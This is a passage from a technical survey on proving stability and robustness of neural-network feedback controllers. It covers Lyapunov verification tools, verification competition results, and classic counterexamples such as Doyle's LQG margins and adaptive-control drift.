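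The form of the reward may favour nonlinear controllers. A force of 2 newtons loses 98 per cent of the reward for low effort, so pushing harder reduces the reward little further. A network can learn to push hard briefly and then hardly at all, whereas a linear controller's response must scale with the error. If the penalty were quadratic and the plant were linear and had no limits, a linear controller would be optimal before any margin requirement was imposed, and using a network would offer much less benefit.

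A more serious limitation is that the certificate uses a simpler model of the plant, with a rigid rod, whereas training used the flexible rod. Junnarkar and colleagues chose this setup to show design with a simple model and training with a detailed one. Engineers often work this way, relying on the margin to cover the difference between the models.

The certified margin doesn't cover the flexible rod, whatever its stiffness. With the published masses, a sudden push on the cart makes the rod's tip accelerate backwards at first, at about an eighth of the forward acceleration that the rigid model predicts. The two models therefore differ in phase by 180 degrees at high frequencies, while the certificate allows 20. The loop may still be stable, because a controller with little gain at those frequencies can tolerate the error. The certified network did earn its reward on the flexible model, but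 only in simulation. The proof applies to the rigid model and leaves out the 20-newton force limit.

An uncertainty weight that grows with frequency, as in the multiplicative models described earlier, would fit this error better than a disk of constant size. The IQC framework allows such weights, but Junnarkar and colleagues used constant ones to keep the computation simple.

### Limiting the gain of every layer

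For a stable plant, the small-gain theorem offers a simpler guarantee. The closed loop is stable if the network's gain stays below the reciprocal of the plant's gain. A network's gain is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, the largest factors by which their matrices can amplify a vector. Training can therefore enforce the limit by rescaling each matrix, without solving a matrix inequality.

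Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, tried this on a linear model of a NASA research aircraft. The model's gain was 30.8, so they limited the gain of each of the network's three layers to 0.31, which limits the whole network's gain to 0.03. The controller was stable but performed poorly, because such a low gain left it little control over the aircraft. They couldn't use the method on their inverted pendulum because it is open-loop unstable.

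They then limited only the hidden layers and checked the finished controller with a matrix inequality over a region of states. On the aircraft, this controller earned almost as much reward as the unrestricted network and had a larger certified region. Its output layer had a spectral norm of 24, hundreds of times more than the small-gain condition would allow for the whole network. On the pendulum, tighter limits on the hidden layers enlarged the certified region but slowed learning. Both plants were linear models, so the certified regions account for the network's nonlinearity but not for a real pendulum's.

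### Policies that respond to disturbances

Youla-type parametrizations avoid the small-gain limit when the model is accurate. They require a plant that is stable by itself or that another controller has already stabilized. At each step the policy predicts the next state and subtracts the prediction from the measured state:

$$\hat w_t = x_t - \hat f(x_{t-1},u_{t-1}).$$

If the model $\hat f$ is exact, the difference is the outside disturbance and doesn't depend on the controller's earlier commands. The policy applies a stable operator $\mathcal M$, such as a network with fading memory, to this signal. Disturbances that die out then produce commands that die out, and the stable plant settles. Since no signal passes repeatedly around the loop, $\mathcal M$ can have any finite gain. Conversely, every policy that stabilizes the plant can be written in this form.

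Training therefore needs no projection if every choice of weights gives a stable $\mathcal M$. Recurrent equilibrium networks are one family with this property. They have the same general form as the recurrent network above, but their weights are computed from free parameters so that the network is always stable. A stable network doesn't by itself make a feedback loop stable, so the loop still needs the Youla arrangement or a separate stability condition.

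Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, identify two drawbacks of these policies. No known family of networks covers all stable operators and only those. The policies also respond to reconstructed disturbances instead of the state, so even a simple proportional controller can be hard for them to learn. A magnitude and direction (MAD) policy therefore splits the command in two:

$$u_t = \bigl|\mathcal M_t(\hat w) + a_t(x_0)\bigr|\;D_t(x), \qquad |D_t| \le 1.$$

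The command's magnitude comes from stable operators acting on the disturbances and the starting state $x_0$. The direction $D_t$ can be any network that reads the current state, because $D_t$ can never increase that magnitude.

With an inexact model, $\hat w_t$ also contains the model's error, which depends on past commands, so the feedback loop returns. Furieri and colleagues then need a small-gain condition,

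$$\text{gain}(\mathcal M) < \frac{1}{\text{gain}(\Delta)\,\bigl(\text{gain}(\mathcal F)+1\bigr)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the model error and $\mathcal F$ maps commands and disturbances to the state. For a plant gain of 10 and a model-error gain of 0.1, the gain of $\mathcal M$ must stay below 0.91. Doubling the model error halves this limit.

If the model is unknown, the policy drops $\mathcal M$ and keeps only $a_t(x_0)$, which fades with time. The guarantee still holds, but mainly because the controller eventually stops acting. The controller barely responds to a disturbance that arrives after the magnitude has faded, so the plant must recover on its own. Such a policy could improve the performance of a tokamak whose vertical position another controller already stabilizes, but it could not replace that controller.

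Furieri and colleagues tested MAD policies in a simulation of two vehicles passing through a narrow corridor. A proportional controller already brought both vehicles to their targets but didn't prevent collisions. After training, MAD policies performed about as well as an unconstrained network, including when the vehicles swapped starting areas. The certificate barely reduced performance here, perhaps because the proportional controller had already stabilized the vehicles. The certificate guarantees that the vehicles settle, but not that they avoid each other.

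### Do certified networks beat certified linear controllers?

In principle, the best certified network performs at least as well as the best linear controller with the same memory and certificate, because the linear controller is a special case of such a network. But training may not find the best network, and the size of any advantage depends on the task.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that a neural controller can outperform every linear controller on the plant $x^+ = 1.5x+u$, with $|u|\le1$ and starting states uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1. A linear controller that stays within this input limit can use a gain of at most 1, so it can at best halve the state in the first step. A network with two ReLU units can use a gain of 1.5 near zero and level off at the limit, which brings every starting state to zero within two steps. Its expected sum of squared states is 0.361, compared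 with at least 0.417 for any linear controller that stays within the limit, even one with memory.

The network in this proof computes exactly $u=-\mathrm{sat}(1.5x)$, a linear controller with its output clipped at the limit. Engineers have long used such controllers, so the theorem shows that clipping helps, not that a trained network outperforms established practice. The same applies to the two-state example, where the network is a clipped LQR with an estimated cost of 1.36, compared with 3.35 for the best unclipped linear gain found. A stronger comparison would test certified networks against clipped LQR and model-predictive control under the same robustness requirement.

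Certified guarantees are conservative partly because of the proof method. In another of Calafiore and El Ghaoui's examples, the matrix inequality certifies a cost of at most $1.30\,x_0^2$, while the true cost is $1.07\,x_0^2$. The gap can be much larger for nonlinear plants. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) simulated an inverted pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. They required a bound on the effect of disturbances and measured the certified region by its area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

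| Method | Certified area | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Direct check of the same controller and certificate function | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Direct check after training both | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

The matrix inequality used quadratic bounds in place of the sine in the pendulum's equation, the torque limit and the activations. The direct check used the functions themselves and certified an area 51 times as large for the same controller. Training the controller and the certificate function together enlarged the area by about another 50 per cent. A separate test left out the disturbances and required only stability, but let the plant's input gain vary by up to 25 per cent in either direction. The corresponding areas were 0.80, 6.0 and 8.1. A matrix inequality is fast enough to solve repeatedly during training, but in this example most of the apparent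 limitation came from the inequality, not the network.

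## Verifying a trained neural controller by computation

Replacing a network's activations with quadratic bounds can lose most of the certifiable region, as the pendulum comparison in the last section showed. Software that checks the functions themselves can certify more, but it takes more computing time. Its inputs are a trained policy, a plant model $dx/dt = f(x,u)$, a region of states and a candidate Lyapunov function $V$, which is often a second neural network. To prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold at every state in the region, the software has to bound $V$ and its rate of change over whole sets of states, because checking even a million grid points would leave out the states between them. A run ends with a proof, a timeout or a counterexample, which is a state where a condition fails. A counterexample rules out the candidate $V$ but does not show that the loop is unstable.

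### Covering every state

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for a state that violates the conditions and complete the proof by showing that none exists. The solver dReal can do this when the conditions include functions such as sine and tanh. It divides the region into boxes and discards each box in which interval arithmetic rules out a violation. If it discards every box, the proof is sound. Otherwise, it returns a state that either violates the conditions or comes within a small tolerance of violating them, so the result can be a false alarm.

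Mixed-integer programming suits ReLU networks because one binary variable per unit can represent whether the unit is on or off, and everything else in the network is linear. An optimizer searches for the largest rate of change of $V$. The result is exact if the plant is also piecewise linear. For other plants, the engineer must first approximate $f$ by linear pieces and bound the error. A network with $N$ units has up to $2^N$ on-off combinations, although the optimizer can often exclude many of them early.

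Bound propagation starts with an approximation and refines it only where necessary. If the input $v$ of a ReLU unit lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\alpha v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Replacing every nonlinearity with such lines gives a linear upper bound on the whole expression, and the maximum of this bound over a box is easy to compute. If that maximum is negative, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the program splits the box, or treats a unit's on and off cases separately, and repeats the calculation on the parts, where the lines fit better. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN optimizes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent and runs the calculation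 on a graphics processor.

Reachability analysis, which needs no Lyapunov function, starts with a set of initial states, computes a set containing every state the loop could reach one step later, and repeats. Tools such as CORA and NNV do this with zonotopes and star sets, two families of shapes that are easy to propagate through a network. Each step adds some over-approximation, so the sets tend to grow and the result usually covers a limited time. However, if a later set fits inside the starting set, the state always stays within the sets already computed.

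ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying dynamical systems, has a category for loops with neural controllers, and its problems are mostly of this finite-time kind. In one, a quadrotor with 12 states must reach its target altitude within a set time. This plant is larger than most neural Lyapunov proofs handle, but the claim covers only a limited set of initial states and only the period up to the time horizon.

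### A counterexample-guided loop by hand

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, introduce their method with the plant

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2.$$

It settles from every starting state, yet Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. A ReLU network computes linear pieces joined together, and on a bounded box very few pieces are enough. Four units can compute

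$$V = |x_1| + c\,|x_2|, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = |x_1|(x_2-1) - c\,|x_2|,$$

with a single weight $c$ to learn. Let the region be the box in which both coordinates lie between $-10$ and 10. Training and verification then alternate:

1. The learner starts with $c=1$. Since $V$ is linear in each quadrant, the verifier treats the quadrants separately. The two with negative $x_2$ pass, because both terms of $dV/dt$ are then negative or zero and vanish together only at the origin. In the upper right quadrant it finds the counterexample $(4,3)$, where $dV/dt = 8-3 = 5$.
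2. The learner adds this state to its training data. It now needs $8-3c<0$ and moves to $c=3$. The verifier returns $(10,10)$, where $dV/dt = 90-30 = 60$.
3. The new state requires $c>9$, and the learner moves to $c=11$. In the upper quadrants $|x_1|\le10$, so $|x_1|x_2 \le 10x_2$ and $dV/dt \le -|x_1|-x_2$. This is negative everywhere except at the origin, which completes the proof.

Bound propagation automatically constructs linear bounds such as $|x_1|x_2\le10x_2$. Interval arithmetic instead bounds each term separately and gives $+100$ for the whole upper right quadrant. Near the corner $(10,10)$, the result is still $+10$ for a box a quarter of the quadrant's width, and becomes negative only at an eighth. For a box with one corner at the origin, the result is never negative, however small the box.

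Hyperlyve follows the same cycle with networks too large to treat by hand. It lists all the linear pieces of $V$ inside the box and checks them in parallel. Because $V$ is linear on each piece, its minimum there is at a corner, so evaluating $V$ at the corners shows whether it is positive throughout the piece. The gradient of $V$ is constant within a piece, so only the nonlinearity of the closed-loop dynamics remains to be bounded. For one unfinished candidate with eight units on the plant above, the box had 16 pieces, ten of which contained a violation.

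The learner then moves each state that violates the decrease condition to the worst state nearby and retrains on the enlarged data set. Its loss function penalizes violations of all three Lyapunov conditions and adds a small penalty for states that only just satisfy them. Yarbrough and colleagues also fix the first layer's biases at zero so that linear pieces of the function meet at the origin. This is necessary because the function must have an isolated minimum at the origin, and such a minimum cannot lie in the interior of a linear piece.

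With finite-precision arithmetic, the software can't exclude only the origin, so it leaves a small region around it unchecked. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the region's radius is $10^{-6}$ in Hyperlyve, and about $10^{-4}$ in FOSSIL and about $10^{-2}$ in LyZNet, two tools that use dReal. An engineer can check this region with a Lyapunov function for the linearized loop, if a bound on the neglected nonlinear terms holds throughout it.

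### Decrease on a box is less than return from a box

Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that a plant is asymptotically stable throughout the box if $V$ decreases throughout it. This doesn't follow in general, because a trajectory can leave the box and enter states that nobody checked. When the plant in the example starts at $(10,10)$, $x_1$ reaches about 8,100 before the plant returns. The certificate with $c=11$ proves return only from the sublevel set $|x_1|+11|x_2|\le10$, which covers less than 5 per cent of the box. The stronger conclusion is still true for this plant, because it returns from every starting state.

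LyZNet and a two-stage method by Li and colleagues certify a region of attraction, whereas FOSSIL and Hyperlyve certify that a Lyapunov function decreases over a box chosen in advance. The larger volume that Yarbrough and colleagues claim for their method is therefore not necessarily a larger set of safe starting states.

### Neural Lyapunov results from 2019 to 2026

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) popularized the counterexample-guided loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. They trained a controller and a small network for $V$ together and used dReal as the verifier. Each call to such a solver takes a lot of computation, and later work tried to make fewer calls. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) searched for counterexamples with fast gradient methods during training, then used α,β-CROWN for the final proof. They also certified loops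 in which the policy receives only measurements and a second network estimates the state.

Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) used the bounds during training, in a method called CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound). The loss penalizes the computed bound over each box instead of the value at sampled points, and training splits the boxes whose bounds remain too loose. This favours networks that are easy to verify. The α,β-CROWN team also sped up its verifier. It reported in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that a new way of discarding parts of boxes more than halved running time on neural Lyapunov problems.

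The Hyperlyve experiments give run times for several methods on the same plants, with a limit of one hour per run.

| Plant | States | Neural controller | Hyperlyve | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, both coordinates up to 10 | 2 | none | 8 s | 12 s | 225 s | 410 s |
| Example above, $x_1$ up to 100 | 2 | none | 19 s | timeout | 175 s | timeout |
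| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 units | 11 s | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | none | 43 s | timeout | 251 s | 425 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 units | 53 min | timeout | timeout | error |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | none | 77 s | timeout | not reported | not reported |

Hyperlyve is clearly fast, but its developers ran these tests themselves. The methods used differently sized networks for $V$, and the averages include only runs that converged. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, while the tools built on α,β-CROWN also had a graphics processor.

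The epidemic model is an easy case, even though it has ten states rather than four. Infection levels cannot be negative, and when the disease dies out near zero, a weighted sum of the levels with suitable positive weights is a Lyapunov function on the whole domain, so one linear piece is enough. The Lorenz system, at the parameters used here, has the Lyapunov function $x^2/\sigma+y^2+z^2$. Even the widened version of the example above needs only the four pieces of the hand calculation, with $c=100$, whereas the trained network had 246.

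Only the pendulum and the robot arm include a neural controller, and the method starts to become difficult to apply with the arm. The arm's policy has about 13,000 parameters. Yarbrough and colleagues certified joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the operating point and joint speeds within 22.5 degrees per second. The network for $V$ had three layers of 14 units and divided this box into 3,010 pieces, about a quarter as many as for the Lorenz system. But the proof took 74 times as long, probably because the arm's equations and its much larger policy were harder to bound within each piece.

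### The Lyapunov benchmarks in VNN-COMP

The VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems and equally priced hardware. One of its problem sets, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it and trained the controller and the Lyapunov function $V$ with CT-BaB. In each instance, the verifier must prove that the stability condition holds for all states with $c_1<V(x)<c_2$ or find a state that violates it.

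In 2025 LSNC-ReLU was in the extended track, for problem sets that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main competition. By 2026 it had moved to the regular track, with 80 instances and a total time limit of about 36 minutes.

| Verifier, 2026 | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 71 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 72 |

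No other verifier earned points on this set. Such a wide gap between finding violations and proving their absence is typical, because a few good guesses can be enough to find a violation, but a proof must cover the whole ring. The developers of α,β-CROWN had an advantage because they designed the problem set, but Vibecheck, which comes from another group, solved the same instances. Verification now takes less than a minute for problems of this size.

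These proofs replace the quadrotor's equations with a shallow ReLU network. The proposers trained it to imitate the equations so that the verifiers would not have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore shows that the policy stabilizes the fitted network in the given rings. An engineer would need a bound on the fitting error throughout the region to apply the proof to the original equations, let alone to a real quadrotor.

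A second problem set, cersyve, contains 12 certificates, six valid and six invalid, for control tasks with two to six states. The property is safety, which requires the plant to respect its constraints and never leave the certified set, but not to settle. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN classified all 12 correctly; NeuralSAT proved four of the six valid ones and PyRAT proved two. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck all solved the full set, while PyRAT and CORA missed one each.

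### Trusting the verifier

A computer-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. The verification competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Even so, on the regular track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Most of NeuralSAT's 94 came from a single set of sentence-classification problems. Vibecheck had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

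These counts probably understate the errors. For most instances nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some problem sets avoid this by including instances with known answers. SoundnessBench contains planted violations that ordinary searches rarely find, and another set contains 100 networks built from solved logic puzzles. In 2025 SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's inputs and reports a property as true if its estimates suggest no violation, answered 33 of those 100 incorrectly.

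Rounding is another difficulty. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so a state very close to the limit can satisfy a property in one arithmetic and violate it in the other. For 2026, the competition organizers stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, because these could make a true property appear false. In the longer term, they want each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such a proof would be stronger evidence in a safety case than a good competition record.

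### Proving that a controller fails

Computers can also prove that a loop is unstable. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) studied learned controllers for simple benchmarks such as swinging up a pendulum. Controllers with a high average reward still had many starting states from which the reward stayed low indefinitely. The simpler controllers in the study had more of these persistent low-reward solutions.

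A limit cycle that appears in a simulation could be an artefact of rounding or of the time step. A computer-assisted proof rules this out by enclosing the numerical orbit in a small set and using interval arithmetic to show that a Newton-type correction maps the set into itself, which implies that the set contains an exact orbit. Cyranka and colleagues used this method to prove that persistent solutions exist and, in some cases, that periodic orbits do.

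Such a proof is stronger than a counterexample to a single candidate Lyapunov function, because no $V$ can certify a region that contains the orbit.

### How far deployed policies are from these proofs

The policies that have run on tokamaks are larger than the certified ones. The TCV policy in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reads 92 measurements and commands 19 coils 10,000 times per second.

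| Loop | Plant states | Controller network | Plant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, proved in 11 s | 2 | 2 layers of 6 units | short equation with a sine |
| Robot arm, proved in 53 min | 4 | 4 layers of 64 units | equations with sines and cosines |
| Quadrotor, proved ring by ring | 6 | part of a benchmark network with 275 parameters | fitted ReLU network |
| EXL-50U tokamak | 386 | 4 layers of 256 units | simulation model |
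| TCV tokamak | currents in coils and vessel, plus the plasma | layers of 256 units | numerical solver for the plasma equilibrium |

The learned LIGO controller acts on a single alignment angle of the mirrors, so it has far fewer signals than either tokamak policy. But a proof has to include the suspension dynamics and any past data the controller stores. If a network takes the last hundred samples of one signal as input, those samples are part of the closed loop's state.

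### Which obstacles matter most

The competition results don't support blaming the size of the networks. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A closer comparison is a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its combined network has 203,000 parameters, about as many as the connections between the hidden layers of the EXL-50U policy. Nine verifiers solved all 60 of its instances. In both cases the properties concern a network's output over a limited set of inputs, and don't involve a plant or a Lyapunov function over a large region.

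Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking the positivity of a ReLU network $V$ is co-NP-complete, and they state the same for checking its decrease. A single violating state is a short proof that a condition fails, but no known general method can confirm in polynomial time that it holds, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking decrease is hard even for quite simple plants, because the hardness follows from a known result about quadratic functions on polytopes. Co-NP-completeness also requires that violations always be quick to check, which is less clear for dynamics with sines and exponentials, where a violating state may have no exact finite description.

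This describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Yarbrough and colleagues enumerated the linear pieces of two reinforcement learning policies with eight inputs each. A lunar lander policy with two layers of 64 units had 734 pieces. The other policy, with two layers of 256 units, had 6.4 million, and listing them took 16 minutes, not including any stability check. Difficulty can also differ between two networks that compute the same function. One VNN-COMP problem set consists of existing networks with some units rewritten so that the output stays the same but verification becomes harder. CT-BaB uses the same freedom to make verification easier.

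A large number of plant states is harder to handle. Methods that split the state space into boxes can need a number of boxes that grows exponentially with the number of states. Cutting each of six coordinates into ten intervals gives a million boxes, which a graphics processor can handle, but cutting each of 386 coordinates once gives about $10^{116}$. A good bound may make most cuts unnecessary, as it did for the image classifier with 150,000 inputs. However, that classifier's inputs vary only slightly around a given image, where linear bounds fit well, while a useful region of attraction has to include large deviations.

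Partial observation raises the dimension further, because a Lyapunov function must depend on the whole closed-loop state, including whatever the policy and its observer store. A plant with $n$ states and a full-size observer gives a closed loop with $2n$ states, so a two-state pendulum requires verification in four dimensions and the EXL-50U model would require it in 772. Policies that read camera images raise another problem, because no equation gives the image as a function of the state. The taxiing example replaces the camera with a generative network, which produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations. This reduces the problem to four inputs, but the result covers only images the network can produce.

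Many simulators also can't be used with these tools as written. Bound propagation needs the plant as a fixed sequence of operations with known bounds, but a plasma simulator may solve an equilibrium equation iteratively at every time step, and the number of iterations can vary. A verifier would have to bound the equation's solution over a set of currents, and tools like those in VNN-COMP aren't built to do this. The input format has also been a limitation, but its second version, released in 2026, makes closed-loop problems easier to state by allowing nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification.

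In discrete time, the verifier must show that $V$ decreases with each sample, which is numerically harder at a fast control rate because each decrease is smaller. If a plasma loop settles at 100 per second and the controller runs at 10 kHz, the displacement shrinks by 1 per cent per sample and $V=y^2$ by 2 per cent, so the bounds must be accurate enough to resolve that 2 per cent.

### Ways round the obstacles

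Model reduction lowers the number of states the verifier must handle. The shape controller that Mele and colleagues tested on TCV used a linear model with 30 states. Splitting each of the 30 coordinates in half still gives about a billion boxes, so reduction alone may not be enough for methods based on splitting. A more promising plan is to give the verifier only the unstable motion and a few strongly nonlinear states, and treat the rest as an uncertain block with bounded gain. For the stable part of a linear model, the standard method of balanced truncation provides such a bound. The combined proof also needs a small-gain condition, and the policy has to depend mainly on the retained states, which is not guaranteed for a network trained on 92 measurements.

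Replacing the simulator with a fitted network, as in LSNC-ReLU, solves the problem of the missing equations but adds an error term. If each component of the true dynamics differs from the fitted one by at most $\varepsilon$, the rate of change of $V$ can exceed the proved value by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes of $V$. In the worked example this sum is 12 and $dV/dt \le -|x_1|-|x_2|$, so $V$ is certain to decrease only where $|x_1|+|x_2|>12\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, states that start with $V\le10$ still end up with $V\le1.32$, but the proof no longer shows that they reach the operating point. The bound $\varepsilon$ must hold at every state in the region, and comparing the fitted network with the simulator at sampled states can't establish that without further assumptions about how smooth both are.

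Matrix inequalities avoid the exponential growth. For a linear plant with 386 states, the matrix $X$ in the quadratic function $x^\top Xx$ has 74,691 unknown entries. The resulting semidefinite program is very large, but its size grows only with the square of the number of states. As the last section explained, the bounds are loose, the plant has to be close to linear, and a proof for an ordinary layered policy on an unstable plant holds only in a restricted region. For a policy that works near one plasma equilibrium, a loose proof on a reduced linear model is probably the most realistic option today.

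Statistical certificates work with any simulator. A million successful random runs put the failure probability below about 3 in a million, by the same calculation as for the 100 toy-plasma runs. This bound doesn't depend on the number of plant states. The verifiers NNV and n2v now offer related guarantees for networks that are too large for their exact methods. They use conformal prediction, which turns test samples into probabilistic bounds.

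A statistical certificate can miss failures confined to a region of small probability. In a region with six coordinates, a box that spans a tenth of the range in each coordinate fills one millionth of the volume, and a million uniform samples miss it with a probability of 37 per cent. In 386 dimensions, a box that spans 90 per cent of every range fills only about $2\times10^{-18}$ of the volume, so uniform sampling would almost certainly never reach it. Disturbances in operation may not follow the sampling distribution, and the feedback loop can repeatedly carry the plant into states that random starts rarely visit. A statistical certificate is therefore most useful when the runs start from realistic states and include realistic disturbances, and engineers have to justify those choices with data from the machine.

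## When the model is wrong: counterexamples and failures of certified loops

A stability proof gives little assurance on a real plant if the loop tolerates only tiny errors in the model. Control theorists have built small examples in which an optimal or provably stable controller tolerates almost no modeling error. Aircraft accidents show related weaknesses in full-size systems, but their causes are harder to isolate.

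### LQR has guaranteed margins and LQG has none

When an LQR measures the whole state, its Nyquist curve stays at least 1 away from $-1$. The disk of radius 1 around $-1$ covers the real axis from $-2$ to 0, so multiplying the loop gain by any factor above one half cannot move the curve onto $-1$, and the loop stays stable. Where the curve crosses the unit circle, it is at least 60 degrees away from $-1$, so the loop also tolerates up to 60 degrees of phase lag.

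Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG, combines an LQR with a Kalman filter, the observer with the smallest estimation error for given noise levels. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this combination of two optimal parts has no guaranteed margins. His plant has two states:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $w$ is a disturbance of intensity $\sigma$ and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller is $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and hats mark estimates. The filter corrects both estimates with the gain $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$.

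Now suppose the actuator delivers $m$ times the command, while the filter still predicts the state with $m=1$. The last two coefficients of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial are

$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - (m-1)\,df,$$

and stability requires both to be positive. If $d$ and $f$ are large, a tiny change of $m$ in either direction makes one of them negative. The full stability test gives these limits:

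| $q = \sigma$ | Gain factors tolerated with LQR | Gain factors tolerated with LQG |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | above 0.50 | 0.924 to 1.063 |
| 1 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 60 | above 0.20 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 9,600 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

With $q=\sigma=1$, an actuator that is 6 per cent too strong destabilizes the loop, and so does about 9 degrees of extra phase lag. Since $df$ always exceeds 16, no choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ raises the upper gain limit above 1.0625. A learned policy that minimized the same cost on the same model would have the same margins. So would a model-predictive controller with a Kalman filter and a Riccati terminal cost, as long as no input limit is active.

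The example refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. This method, which became known as loop transfer recovery, sacrifices some estimation accuracy. If the designer of this loop assumes that the disturbance enters only at the plant input, with an intensity of $10^6$, the loop with $q=1$ tolerates gain factors from 0.52 to 6 and 51 degrees of lag.

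As with the toy plasma, a high gain reduces the delay margin. With $q=10^6$, the LQR on Doyle's plant has a phase margin of almost 90 degrees, but a delay of 1.6 milliseconds destabilizes the loop.

### Controllers that are fragile to their own coefficients

Errors in the controller itself can also invalidate a robustness certificate. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gives examples of controllers, designed with standard optimal and robust methods including H-infinity synthesis and the structured singular value, for which vanishingly small changes to the coefficients destabilize the loop. These controllers usually also had very poor gain and phase margins, so an ordinary margin calculation would have exposed many of them.

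The paper started a debate, and Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998) published a one-page *Author's reply*. Mäkilä (1999) critiqued the original paper in *Fragility and robustness puzzles*, while discussing how sensitive poles and zeros are in standard parametrizations. A small example shows why the parametrization matters. A digital filter with four poles at 0.99 becomes unstable if a pole reaches 1. If the software stores the coefficients of the expanded polynomial $(z-0.99)^4$, lowering the last one by $10^{-8}$ moves a pole to 1, and rounding to single precision can cause a larger error. If the software instead runs four first-order filters in sequence, each coefficient tolerates an error of about 1 per cent.

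Some fragility therefore comes from how engineers represent a controller's coefficients, and they can remove it without changing the controller's behaviour. Changing the representation does not improve poor gain and phase margins.

### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

An adaptive controller changes its own gains during operation. By 1980 theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable on plants with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the plant's relative degree, its number of poles minus its number of zeros, was known. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) argued that no physical plant meets this condition, because every plant has unmodelled dynamics at high frequencies.

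Their simulated plant was

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229},$$

and the controller's design included only the first factor. That factor alone is stable under any positive feedback gain, but the full plant becomes unstable at a gain of about 17. At 16.1 radians per second its phase lag reaches 180 degrees.

| Set point | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
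| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability observed |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | output appears to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | constant, 3.0 | output appears to settle, then unstable |

The last two runs fail because the feedback gain drifts slowly upward. The scheme adjusts this gain by integrating the product of the measured output and the tracking error. A disturbance appears in both signals, so their product contains its square, which never averages to zero. The gain keeps rising until it passes the limit that the model omits. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left at the output. Halving that disturbance quadruples the time, so a trial run could easily end before anything looked wrong.

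Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the schemes the paper criticized, welcomed it in a commentary printed with it. He explained that when the set point is constant, many combinations of gains fit equally well, and disturbances push the controller along this line of combinations. He proposed monitoring whether the signals contain enough information to adapt and, if they do not, adding a test signal or switching adaptation off. Several practical systems already did this. Later theorists added safeguards to the update laws, but according to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, quantifiable and practically useful margins for adaptive systems long remained an open problem. The thesis proposes a solution for linear plants whose states are all measured.

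A neural policy with fixed weights and no memory can't drift in this way, but the result is a warning about policies that keep learning during operation.

### The Bode integral

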